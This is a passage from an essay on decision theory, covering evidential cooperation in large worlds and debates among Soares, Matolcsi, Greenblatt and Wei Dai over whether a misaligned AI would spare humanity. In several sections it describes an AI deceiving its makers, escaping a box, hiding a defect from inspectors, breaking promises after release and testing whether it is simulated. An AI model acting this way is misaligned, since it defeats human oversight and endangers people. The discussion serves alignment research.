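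Unequal numbers complicate the deal. Suppose that ten million agents hold the first set of values and one million hold the second, with the same influences as before. If everyone helped at every opportunity, the larger group's values would lose 200,000 and gain only 30,000. But if the larger group helped one time in ten and the smaller group every time, each group's values would lose 20,000 and gain 30,000. So the two groups need to help at different rates, which they must work out without speaking to each other.

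An agent also doesn't have to help the same agents who help it. Suppose that Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's, and Charlie's influences Alice's. Alice should help Charlie. If she follows the rule "help whoever influences me", Bob is more likely to follow it too, which for him means helping Alice.

### Bargaining without a bargaining table

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem between players who cannot talk. Each player has a type, which specifies what it values and what it is able to do. Players know their own type and have beliefs about how common each type is elsewhere. If a player's utility is the sum of what all n players contribute to its values, its expected utility is

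own contribution + (n − 1) × [for each type, the probability that another player has that type × what such a player contributes, added up over all types].

When n is large, the player's own contribution hardly matters. Adding up contributions suits someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing in the universe, but not someone who cares about the average.

All the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities if they are to leave no possible gain unused. Suppose that one civilisation stops making gardens when another garden would take 2 units of computation, while a second continues until another would take 3. If the first made one more garden and the second made one fewer, they would have the same total number of gardens but use one less unit of computation.

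Civilisations that share such a goal would specialise. In *Universes can specialize*, Stein-Perlman (2026) imagines a universe unusually good for making diamonds. Its inhabitants should make diamonds for diamond-lovers elsewhere, even if they would rather have something else and no diamond-lover can repay them directly. Stein-Perlman compares this to earning credit in a market, but thinks it may be better described as adopting a common goal.

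The agents still have to choose the weights. Oesterheld discussed putting all the value systems on a common scale and adding them up. Treutlein objects that this can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated, and prefers to derive the weights from a bargaining solution. The Nash solution is a leading candidate because many agents might independently settle on it.

Treutlein also needs an equilibrium concept that, unlike the Nash equilibrium, allows for correlation between the players' choices. In a dependency equilibrium, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn described in 2007, each player considers what the others will probably do given each choice it could make. Suppose both players in the star swap believe that they will almost certainly cooperate, but that if either defected, the other would too. A player then expects a payoff of 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects,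 so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it makes some players better off than in a Nash equilibrium and none worse off. Correlated reasoning could therefore support many deals, and dependency equilibrium doesn't determine which one the players will reach. It also takes their beliefs about correlation as given. If they believe their choices are independent, only Nash equilibria remain.

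A compromise that includes everyone can also be unstable, because two groups might do better by trading only with each other, and their deal might harm a third. Treutlein shows that if outsiders respond to a breakaway by serving their own values, there may be no compromise that every subgroup would want to keep. If a breakaway group instead expects the outsiders to choose whichever of their own efficient strategies is worst for it, a stable compromise always exists. Agents who can't communicate would have to guess which coalition they belong to.

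### Why doubt shrinks the gains

Doubt about whether a partner exists reduces the gains from trade in two ways, because the partner is less likely to be there and also gives less if it is. Treutlein credits Armstrong with noticing this "double decrease". In a simple version, an agent that raises its partner's utility by x lowers its own by x²/2, so each further unit of help takes more from it than the last. If the partner exists with probability q, each agent should help until another unit of help would lower its own utility by q, which means giving q units. It loses q²/2 and receives q units with probability q, for an average gain of q² − q²/2 = q²/2. This gain is 1/2 when the agent is sure of its partner and 1/8 at even odds.

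The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns to resources diminish. Treutlein considers two types of player with equal resources, which each player can divide between its own values and the other type's. Suppose each player thinks that a share q of the other players have the other type's values. The table shows what the best symmetric deal would give each side in two cases. In the first, value grows with the square root of resources. In the second, value grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of units of resources, and each player has a trillion units.

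| Share thought to have the other values | Square root: budget given to the other type | Square root: gain from trade | Logarithm: budget given to the other type | Logarithm: gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 95% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 10% |

With square-root returns, trade almost disappears once each type thinks the other is rare. With logarithmic returns, a tenth of the budget is worth 11/12 as much as the whole budget, so players with different values can give each other a great deal while giving up little. The two types are in fact equally common in all three rows, but in the lower rows each takes its own values as evidence that most others share them, and this difference in beliefs reduces trade. Treutlein argues that doubts about whether the others reason in the right way have the same effect and can be included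 in q.

### How far correlation reaches

Finnveden asks how much evidence a person's choice to help provides about people with different values, compared with people who share that person's values. One view is that it provides just as much, because the argument for ECL is nearly the same whatever one values. Another is that a choice is mostly evidence about agents who are especially similar, and having the same values may be part of being similar. Finnveden tentatively concludes that the choice provides at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values.

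With equal numbers on both sides, a figure of 10% means that helping is worthwhile only if giving up 1 unit produces more than 10 for the other values. Trades at 3 to 1 would then not be worthwhile, though Oesterheld's 100-to-1 favour would be. Finnveden's figure is also for other people's values. Aliens' minds and circumstances probably differ more from ours, and those of misaligned AIs differ even more.

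Buhler (2025), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, argues that correlation is much more fragile than this. For two agents' choices to be correlated, they need compatible decision theories, similar ways of forming beliefs and compatible evidence. Even one person may react differently to the same fact depending on their mood or on who tells them. Buhler thinks agents who meet all these conditions will usually have a common background, just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. These agents will therefore tend to have the same values, and the values of any exceptions will be very hard to predict. Buhler wrote this in 2023 and no longer agreed with all of it when posting it.

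But fragility alone doesn't defeat ECL. Moods and chance remarks also weaken the correlation between agents with the same values, so they reduce s as well as o. The objection succeeds only if they weaken the correlation much more between agents with different values. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly far more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. Nobody has measured the ratio for any pair of minds with different values. Kundu and colleagues found that language models judged their similarity to other models poorly even after reading the other model's reasoning, and no one can read the reasoning of an agent beyond the horizon.

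Distant agents also face different options, so it isn't clear which of their choices corresponds to one of ours. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggests that they can still face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who practises ECL. A commenter doubted this because, when an agent has to make a particular sacrifice, its choice may be evidence only about others facing that same sacrifice, and not about those who made the general commitment.

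Knowledge can destroy correlation as well. An EDT agent can influence only what it doesn't already know. If an EDT superintelligence had worked out everything we will do, it would regard our choices as fixed, and correlation would give it no reason to help us, though an updateless agent might still help.

A deeper worry is that there may be no fact about how strongly two agents' choices correlate. Suppose Alice and Bob know each other's source code but can't fully predict each other. Alice considers making a cooperative commitment, but she decides against it because her estimation methods lead her to predict that Bob would respond badly. Bob uses different methods and predicts that he would have responded well. Since Alice never makes the commitment, neither prediction is tested and neither agent learns anything. Both could become excellent mathematicians and still disagree about what Bob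 would have done.

Finnveden gives a partial reply in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*: EDT agents will seek evidence that can bring their estimates together, as long as getting it takes few enough resources and it might change their minds about the deal. Neighbours could also cooperate occasionally and observe the result. Agents who can never meet can't do this, and evidence about minds in general may not show how one particular stranger would have responded.

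### Guessing what strangers want

An agent that wants to help distant strangers has to know something about what they value. Oesterheld thinks that studying how evolution and culture shape values provides at least weak evidence, but admits that nobody can say what ECL implies about, for example, legalising marijuana. Evolved civilisations that spread and last probably tend to want more resources and to prefer cooperative neighbours to hostile ones. Purely local traditions are less likely to matter to agents in other galaxies.

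ECL can favour a widely shared value over a rarer one, even when the agents who hold it correlate less with the person deciding. In one of Finnveden's examples, ten times as many agents share a person's view of what counts as suffering as share their vision of a good future, but those agents correlate with the person only half as strongly on average. ECL would then increase the value of work to reduce suffering fivefold for that person, relative to work on their vision.

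Buhler objects that an agent needs to know the values of those whose choices correlate with its own. They may not be typical, so even an accurate survey of the universe's values wouldn't be enough. A civilisation that guesses badly makes sacrifices for agents whose choices don't correlate with its own. Given this uncertainty, Finnveden suggests looking for actions that many value systems would welcome, and leaving the details to later generations who know more. That lowers the risk of helping the wrong agents, but actions that benefit almost everyone a little may not produce the 10-to-1 returns that a weak correlation requires.

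Another approach, called acausal normalcy, is to look for shared norms instead of individual trading partners. A civilisation can find such norms without simulating strangers by asking which norms reflective civilisations would support if they were all asking the same question, much as two FairBots cooperate through proofs about each other. Moral philosophers have arguably long done something like this.

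Respect for boundaries is a plausible example of such a norm. Cells have membranes, people have skin and states have borders, so perhaps beings everywhere would agree that one should get permission before crossing someone's boundary. The norm might require visitors to get a civilisation's consent before landing on its planet. By contrast, a norm against existing is unlikely to be widely accepted, because most species want to continue existing.

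All these examples come from one planet, which is a small sample. A very powerful civilisation might also have less reason than a weak one to want such protection. A norm against invasion doesn't directly help a partner too far away to invade. Following the norm here would benefit that partner only if the partner cared how others here were treated. Even the proposal's author doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

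### How much difference ECL might make

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, estimates how much more we should value making misaligned AI treat distant civilisations well. Such work might include avoiding spiteful values in AIs, or preventing AIs from making rash early commitments. Helping a random civilisation is worth something to us even without ECL, to the extent that its values overlap with ours. Let f be the average overlap, from 0 to 1. Let r be how strongly our choices correlate with civilisations to the extent that their values differ from ours, relative to how strongly they correlate to the extent that their values are the same. ECL then multiplies the value of helping a random civilisation by

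1 + r(1 − f)/f.

To estimate f, Finnveden supposes a one-in-three chance of ending up with simple values, which a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values would share. Otherwise, Finnveden would end up with complex values and care 10% as much about benefits to other evolved civilisations as about benefits to Finnveden's own. This averages to about 18%. Finnveden feels "pretty clueless" about r and puts it at one third. These estimates give a multiplier of about 2.5, and Finnveden guesses that further thought would put it between 1.5 and 10.

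The multiplier depends heavily on both inputs:

| Overlap in values (f) | Relative correlation (r) | Multiplier | Value of helping a random civilisation, relative to helping our own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1/10 | 1.5 | 0.26 |
| 18% | 1/3 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 18% | 1 | 5.6 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 1/3 | 34 | 0.34 |

The last row shows that a multiplier can be large because someone cared very little about aliens to begin with. The estimate also assumes that other civilisations face a comparable choice between helping themselves and helping others broadly, and that our choices don't correlate with those of misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including such AIs would at most double the value of the work. The calculation doesn't estimate how valuable the work was before accounting for ECL, so even a multiplier of 10 wouldn't show that it should be a priority.

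Other researchers have made rougher guesses. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL is about as good for his values as multiplying the resources of like-minded agents by 1.5 to 5. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that answering the main questions about ECL would be 5–10% as valuable as answering the main questions about aligning AI, but later thought the numbers behind this guess were too low. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on ECL, but according to its *Overview*, this work is not currently one of its priorities.

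### Deals that nobody can check

Under ECL, agents have a reason not to cheat even though none will ever find out whether the others did their part. An agent that cheats gets evidence that similar agents are cheating too. Likewise, a civilisation that makes only a token attempt to build cooperative AIs should expect token attempts from civilisations like itself.

This reply covers only agents whose choices correlate. Suppose that, in the example with a million agents on each side, 40% of those with the other values never help, whatever anyone else does. Then o falls from 10,000 to 6,000, and helping now gains 18,000 but loses 20,000. Free riders can make helping a net loss just by being numerous, without deceiving anyone, and they benefit whenever someone serves the values they share with more cooperative agents.

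### Why a CDT agent stays out

A CDT agent sees no gain in any of this, because it would lose 1 unit by helping and would have no effect on what strangers beyond the horizon do, however many there are and however closely they resemble it. If everyone reasons this way, the result is the Nash equilibrium of Treutlein's model, in which each civilisation serves only its own values and none of them gains from trade.

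The methods that allowed CDT agents to cooperate in other settings mostly fail here. Submitting FairBot, for example, is useless when nobody will read it. Caring enough about others would still work, as it did in the twin dilemma, but the agent would then be acting on its own values and would stop helping if those values changed. An LDT agent with purely local values would not trade either, because nothing that happened elsewhere could benefit it.

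Someone who only leans towards CDT might still take part. MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that people who are unsure which decision theory is right should give more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. In the example with a million agents on each side, helping loses 1 unit if CDT is right and gains 10,000 if EDT is right, so a credence in EDT of just over 0.01% would be enough. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that betting on such a tiny credence looks like Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous reward that will almost certainly never come. But it argues that nobody should be that confident in CDT, because it seems to give bad advice in several thought experiments.

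Even a CDT agent might have a reason to cooperate with other branches of a many-worlds universe, because a commitment it makes before the world splits physically affects what its successors do in every later branch. The agent has no such influence over a civilisation that has always been beyond its reach.

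## Humanity bargaining with a misaligned AI

An AI that had taken over the Earth would have the people who made it close at hand, hoping to be left alive, so it would not have to guess what they want as it would with distant strangers. If it wanted only paperclips, it could leave humans one planet, or one star, and still turn nearly everything else within reach into paperclips. Some people who have read about LDT expect the AI to be this generous, because LDT agents are good at cooperating. Soares thinks they have misunderstood the theory and that the AI would leave us nothing.

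### What humans have to sell

Soares's paperclip maximiser defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and it would treat humans the same way unless sparing them got it more paperclips. Humans do have something to offer for a while, if they have the AI locked in a box where it can make no paperclips. If they release it in return for half of the universe, it can fill the other half with paperclips, and both sides gain. Soares expects that in reality the AI would manipulate its way out, or its makers would release it anyway because a competitor was close behind. But he thinks the bargain would fail even without these problems.

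The humans have to release the AI before it gives them anything. By the time it has to keep its side of the deal, it controls everything and nobody can punish it for cheating, so a CDT agent would cheat. An LDT agent would keep the deal, but only if the humans' decision to release it had depended on whether it would. Suppose they study the AI, don't fully understand it, and think there is a 50% chance that it will hand over half of the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than they expect from the next lab's AI, so they release it. Soares points out that they would have released an AI that was going to cheat for the same reason, and that AI would keep the whole universe instead of half.

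Suppose humans ask a misaligned AI for a share s of the universe in return for releasing it. Let h be the chance that they release the AI if it will pay, and t the chance that they release it if it won't. An AI that will pay gets h(1 − s) of the universe on average, and one that won't gets t. Paying is better for the AI only when s is less than (h − t)/h, the proportion by which the chance of release is lower for an AI that won't pay. To get half of the universe, the humans must be less than half as likely to release an AI that won't pay as one that will.

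### Reading the AI's mind

Soares doubts that humans could distinguish an AI that would keep its bargains from one that only seems like it would. The AI has a good reason to make itself easy to understand, but a better reason to only appear easy to understand. It could hide a component that an alien superintelligence would find but humans would miss, then keep its bargains with anyone able to find the component and betray everyone else.

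In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so a buyer who is more than 80% sure the car works should buy it. But if the salesman can see that the buyer knows nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one, no matter how many working cars are on the lot.

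A boxed AI might also make a promise sincerely, then grow into a different mind, a superintelligence that saw no reason to keep it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. FairBot can hold its opponent to a bargain because it can prove what the opponent will do. Humans would have to do something similar for a mind that didn't exist yet.

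Humans bargaining with a misaligned AI would also have to check what its promise meant. A commitment to fill half the universe with good things is worthless if the AI's concept of "good things" means human-shaped piles of paperclips. Soares concludes that anyone able to verify all this could build an aligned AI instead and would have no need to bargain.

He adds that the humans wouldn't have to offer half of the universe in any case. They could store the AI on a disk unless it wrote the code of a successor that would verifiably spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value. If it refused, they could try another AI. A reader pointed out that all the AIs the lab might create could follow a policy of refusing low offers, like a stubborn responder in the ultimatum game, in which case trying another AI would gain the humans nothing.

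Competition between labs makes the humans' position worse, because the AIs can divide between themselves whatever the humans ask for. The same reader imagined that one lab's AI wants paperclips, the next lab's wants staples, and the humans at the first lab demand half of the universe. If the first AI agrees, it gets half and the second gets nothing. Both AIs do better if the first refuses and stays in its box, and the second takes over and uses three quarters of the universe for paperclips and one quarter for staples.

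### Wei Dai's complaint

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, thinks Yudkowsky's own early writing encouraged the hope that Soares rejects. About fifteen years earlier, in an online discussion of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate even when nobody could observe them, though they could lose out if less capable players mistakenly expected them to defect. Wei Dai takes this argument to imply that humans could "cooperate" by building a misaligned superintelligence, which would then "cooperate" by treating them well.

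Yudkowsky replied that by a less capable player he had meant one that could still simulate the others faithfully, and that he hadn't realised the discussion was about humans. Wei Dai pointed to another of his comments in the discussion, about how Wei Dai personally should reason when facing a smart player.

Another participant denied that humans and the AI they build are in a prisoner's dilemma, because humans can't make their choice depend on the AI's. Wei Dai answered that players in a prisoner's dilemma never see each other's choices, and that it was Yudkowsky who had suggested they could still respond to each other through prediction. Wei Dai seems right about the game, but this doesn't help the humans, since LDT recommends cooperating only with a player whose choice depends on one's own. Wei Dai called the dispute a historical footnote, but it shows how easily people can slip from saying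 that LDT agents cooperate with each other to saying that they cooperate with humans.

### Asking for a star instead of half the universe

Humans could ask for much less, such as a single star system, which Soares roughly estimates to be 10⁻²⁴ of the resources an AI from Earth could reach. The formula above implies that giving up that much is worthwhile for the AI if being a traitor lowers its chance of release by more than one part in 10²⁴. It seems absurd to deny that human inspectors have at least that good a chance of noticing a traitor.

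Soares does deny it, because the AI can wait until after its release to decide. It can then study what the inspectors did and see that they looked in the wrong place. Reaching 10²⁴ to 1 confidence in this takes about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses, which Soares thinks a superintelligence could gather if it devoted a star's worth of resources to the question. Being updateless wouldn't make the AI more generous, because a policy of paying only people who could have spotted a traitor doesn't reduce its chance of being released by anyone else.

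*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI would need a reason to spare Earth's sunlight, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its energy. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a hole for us by giving up only that fraction. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. He could easily afford to give any particular stranger that much, but he won't do so unless he wants to.

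One commenter accepted Soares's argument about half of the universe but not his conclusion about tiny shares. The commenter thought misaligned AIs were fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. An AI might do this because it cared slightly about humans, or because somebody else made it worthwhile.

### Payment from worlds where alignment succeeded

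David Matolcsi (2024) proposed a way to pay the AI in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He doesn't claim the idea as his own, and traces it back to a message that Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. The payment comes from people in worlds where humanity succeeds at alignment:

1. They spread across the universe and use a small part of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI.
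2. In some of these simulations a misaligned AI takes over. The simulations are good enough that a newly powerful AI can't tell that it is in one.
3. If the AI leaves the humans alive and changes its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe. It must make the change before it becomes clever enough to find out where it is.
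4. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before making the change, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a computer to run on.

A real misaligned AI must now consider that it might be one of the simulated ones. Let p be the probability that it is. By sparing the humans, it gains 10 planets if it is simulated and loses 1 if it isn't, for an average gain of 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1. This is positive when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. At even odds, the AI gains 4.5 planets on average.

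The threshold rises if the AI doubts that the simulators will keep their word. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, the expected reward is 5 planets, and p must be above 1/6. Matolcsi would also give 2 planets to an AI that killed everyone but kept running faithful copies of their minds. If running the copies takes almost none of the AI's resources, it should prefer to leave people physically alive when 11p − 1 is more than 2p, or p is above 1/9.

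The AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory to accept the deal. If it is simulated, its behaviour physically causes the reward, so a CDT agent has the same reason to spare humans as to cooperate with the program that sometimes simulates its opponent. A CDT agent loses this reason once it knows that it is real, so it has to change its code before then. An updateless AI might spare humans even after learning that it is real. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Soares, argues that such an AI wouldn't have to be simulated, as long as the people in successful worlds could predict it accurately.

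Soares had already rejected a version in which humans run the simulations with resources the AI gives them. An AI that hands over half of the universe and later gets 1% back ends up with 51%, when it could have kept all of it. Matolcsi's version avoids this problem because what the AI gets in return comes from resources it did not supply.

### Whether the survivors can afford it

Soares's first objection was that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. Suppose that alignment fails in 999 worlds for every one where it succeeds, and each successful world runs 100 simulations with a reward of 10 planets in each. The AI then has a 100/1,099 chance of being in a simulation, just above 1/11, which makes sparing humans barely worthwhile. If each successful world instead runs one simulation with a reward of 1,000 planets, the chance is only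 1/1,000, but sparing humans is still barely worthwhile. Either way, the successful world gives up 1,000 planets to save 999 in the failed worlds. Matolcsi agrees, but would still run many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not be moved by a tiny chance of an enormous reward.

The deal therefore depends on how much the successful worlds can offer in total. In Soares's terms, if humanity succeeds in 1/X of worlds and spends 1/Y of its resources there on the AI's goals, the offer is worth 1/(XY) of a universe. That must be more than the AI would give up by sparing the humans. The table shows the share of its resources that each successful world would have to give, assuming all the worlds are the same size.

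| What the AI gives up | Share of its universe | One failure per success | 1,000 failures per success | A billion failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One year of expansion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/5 |
| Half of the universe | 1/2 | 1/2 | impossible | impossible |

The middle row matters because the AI may lose more than a planet by sparing us. The fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, which would make it uninhabitable. By Ord's figures, each year of delay puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach. Matolcsi allows for a loss of up to one part in 100 million if other civilisations are expanding towards us, and thinks enough people would gladly contribute towards giving the AI one part in 10 million. Another commenter added that the humans the AI spared might build a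 rival during the extra year.

Soares suspects that there are far more failures per success than people assume. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance shouldn't conclude that it succeeds in 20% of the branches of a many-worlds universe that start from today. The outcome may be nearly settled already, without our knowing which way. He compares this to the speed of light. We might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can exceed it, but that doesn't mean one photon in a billion does. If a doomed world needed 80 independent coin tosses to go its way to succeed, only about one branch in 10²⁴ would succeed, and the survivors could barely buy one star for the others with everything they had. (Soares's own rough figure was 75.)

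Matolcsi answers that there is no reason to consider only branches that split off from today onward. A branch that split off 200 years ago could contain a civilisation enough like ours to have the same idea. Soares agrees that fifty years of chance events could produce quite different people, and that some of them might do much better, but objects that they would be more distantly related to us and would have a huge number of other doomed populations to care about.

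Greenblatt and Matolcsi also doubted that anyone who believed in such extreme odds should be working on AI safety. Suppose Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by just one in ten billion. Chance events before his birth could easily have led to someone else being born instead, so a few such events can change humanity's prospects by about that much, which is vastly more than one in 10²⁴. Soares still guessed that saving a doomed Earth, starting from today, would take more than 75 lucky coin tosses, but said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

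This argument works only for the deals that require the fewest resources. If ten billion worlds fail for each one that succeeds, the survivors could secure a star for every failed world with a tiny part of their resources. But making up for a year's delay in each failed world would take twice the resources they have.

### Other bidders and transaction costs

The survivors may not be the only ones making offers. An AI that wants staples could offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximiser turns its last planet into staples. Someone else might be running the simulations and would reward the AI for building gold obelisks. A victorious AI could also run its own simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring humans.

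Matolcsi thinks humans would be hard to outbid for the Earth. He would give a whole galaxy in a world where we win to keep the Earth in a world where we lose. An AI that values every planet equally has no reason to give up more than one planet for it, and few other agents would have a special attachment to ours. Running simulations takes few resources, so bidders would compete mostly on the rewards they offer.

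Survivors also don't know what the AIs in failed worlds want. Suppose these AIs have a hundred different goals, all equally common. The survivors in each successful world can pick one goal at random by simulating how such AIs arise, then use resources to advance it. Paperclip maximisers then get paperclips from only one successful world in a hundred, but they have to spare humans in only one failed world in a hundred, so the terms are the same as if every AI wanted paperclips.

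Soares doubted that survivors could pick so accurately. They might use nearly all their resources on AIs that looked plausible but almost never existed. Matolcsi proposed a bet on this, to be decided by a panel of judges, and while they were working out the terms, Soares conceded that his argument was wrong. If AIs can't tell whether they are simulated, and their goals are distributed the same way inside and outside the simulations, they gain overall by accepting the deal. The survivors could also wait until a real civilisation nearby was about to lose control of its AI, and use that AI.

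### An AI that knows where it is

A superintelligence might work out that it is not in a simulation. Soares expects this to be easy if the simulators are humans with anything like today's technology. The AI would know that it needed a vast amount of computing power to run, and reality is the first place where it would find that much. It could set itself problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring very large numbers. It could also trade on the stock market and see whether the market reacted as millions of real people would.

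These tests would be less useful against simulators who controlled much of a universe. Matolcsi suggests that they could interfere with a simulated AI's senses, or even its thoughts. If all else failed, they could let life evolve on real planets under an artificial sky. The AI would also have to commit before it could run its most revealing tests. This makes the proposal fairly robust against a young AI, but it requires the AI to take seriously a benefit it has never seen, which Matolcsi admits it might not do.

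Soares raises another objection for the case where the AI cares about its own experiences, averaged over all its copies, rather than about paperclips. Creating copies that will fare badly unless they obey would then be a threat, and LDT agents don't give in to threats. Matolcsi replies that even a disobedient copy would get a computer to live on, so it would be better off than if nobody had created it. Whether this answers the objection depends on what the AI would otherwise have expected, which is the usual difficulty in deciding what counts as a threat.

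### Whether the winners would pay

In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Wei Dai doubted that people today could commit anyone to carrying it out. A child may solemnly promise to spend all his money on comic books when he is rich, but the adult will ignore the promise. Matolcsi thought the adult might keep a promise to spend only one hundred-millionth of his money. Wei Dai was unconvinced. A rich person hardly misses a little money, but people in the far future might value each additional galaxy as much as the last, in which case giving up even a tiny fraction would be a real sacrifice.

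They might also think the trade is bad in itself, since it gives up ten planets to save one. Soares guesses that one large flourishing universe is worth more than twice as much as two half-sized ones. Matolcsi replies that not everyone has to agree, because a minority who remember being afraid for their families could make the trade with their own share.

Greenblatt describes an arrangement that doesn't depend on charity. Suppose that three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI, and that their inhabitants would give up a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they agree that the planets that keep control will give resources to the AIs on the other planets in exchange for sparing people, everyone survives unless all three planets lose control. That raises each planet's chance of survival from 50% to 87.5%.

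Soares compares humanity's place in such a scheme to that of a lifelong smoker who tries to buy cancer insurance with a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. More careful civilisations could look at us and decline. Greenblatt answers that these civilisations would have wanted to join before they knew how competent they were, and an updateless agent acts on that earlier view. Soares doesn't think updatelessness requires agents to ignore a fact so closely tied to their own ability to think.

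The failures may also be correlated. If alignment is very hard, other planets will tend to fail when we do, leaving fewer to provide the insurance. Greenblatt thinks that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than 0.1% of civilisations like ours would keep control. At roughly 1,000 failures per success, the insurance would be enough to cover a planet and a year's delay.

Despite his concession, Soares still sees the whole scheme as a complicated version of selling humans to aliens. An AI might store scans of people's brains in case it later met a civilisation willing to buy them. The aliens could pay the AI one star for the humans and give the humans another, rather than using a simulation to reward the AI with two stars for leaving humans one. Soares now accepts that some buyers might act out of obligation under an agreement like Greenblatt's. But he expects many to have purposes of their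 own, so our future would more likely be strange than pleasant.

### Three possible sources of mercy

An AI's decision theory is one of three things that could lead it to spare us, and a change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the others. Logical decision theory (LDT) lets an AI respond to benefits that it can't observe or cause, but it doesn't produce those benefits. A paperclip maximiser that follows LDT and expects nothing in return for sparing us kills everyone, just as one that follows causal decision theory would.

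An AI might also leave us something without any bargain if it cared about humans even a trillionth as much as about paperclips. Soares thinks that giving an AI real kindness is about as hard as aligning it completely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs, trained to talk like honourable people, may keep their promises, but they don't expect this to last as the AIs grow more intelligent.

An AI might also have goals that are easy to satisfy, such as survival. Matolcsi suggests asking an AI that wants only to survive for much more than a planet. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to an aligned successor that promised to protect it. They would give it a 50% chance if it merely spared the humans, and at most 25% otherwise. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, it should hand over power unless living under the successor would lower its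 chance of survival in reality by more than 50 percentage points, because handing over power raises its chance in a simulation by that much more than merely sparing the humans. Greenblatt objected that anyone else could make such an AI a similar offer, so humans shouldn't expect to receive the whole universe. Matolcsi agreed that this part of the plan was less likely to work.

The third source is the values of whoever makes the offer. Matolcsi's simulators make theirs because they care about the Earth far more than its size justifies. If they valued every planet equally, an AI with the same goals and decision theory would receive no offer and have no reason to spare us.

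Even a successful deal might come too late for many people. If nuclear weapons were the AI's surest way to take over, losing a few planets from its reward wouldn't deter it from using them, because waiting would risk the whole universe. One commenter described trade between worlds as a multiplier on humanity's success at alignment. Successful worlds can help failed ones, but only with what they have won, so the possibility of trade gives people today no reason to work less hard on alignment.

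## An AI that starts with causal decision theory and rewrites itself

A paperclip maximiser that follows CDT defects against its own copy, pays predictable blackmailers and never trades with agents beyond its horizon. It loses paperclips each time, and a capable AI would notice. If it could change its own code, it might replace CDT with a better theory, and then it would hardly matter which theory its makers had started it with. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on FDT was done, long expected the first powerful AIs to improve themselves in this way, so it is puzzling that its researchers gave decision theory such a high priority.

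*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that a CDT agent would fix only part of the problem by rewriting itself. The agent wants to stop using CDT, but it compares possible replacements by their physical effects, as it compares everything else. Logical decision theorists call the program it would choose Son-of-CDT.

### Copies made before and after the rewrite

Suppose an AI following CDT gains the ability at 7am to rewrite its code. At 8am someone will copy it, and the two copies will play the twin dilemma, each for its own gain. If the AI leaves its code alone, both copies will defect and get 0. If it adds an instruction to cooperate with its copy, both copies will inherit the instruction, cooperate, and get 1 each. The rewrite physically causes both to cooperate, so a CDT agent will make the rewrite.

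Now suppose that someone copied the AI at 6am, and that each copy can rewrite itself at 7am. Each reasons that changing its own code can't change the other's, so adding an instruction to cooperate would leave it 1 worse off whatever the other does. Neither adds the instruction, and both get 0. Only the time of copying differs from the previous case.

Soares and Fallenstein trace the difference to the passage of time. A CDT agent holds fixed whatever its present act can't affect, and that covers more of the world as time passes. At 7am the AI can foresee that its later self will treat as fixed some things the AI can still influence now. It prevents this by writing a successor that will always do what is best as judged from 7am. Decision theorists call CDT unstable under reflection for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise hold that a CDT agent would give up CDT for future dilemmas but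 keep it for those already under way.

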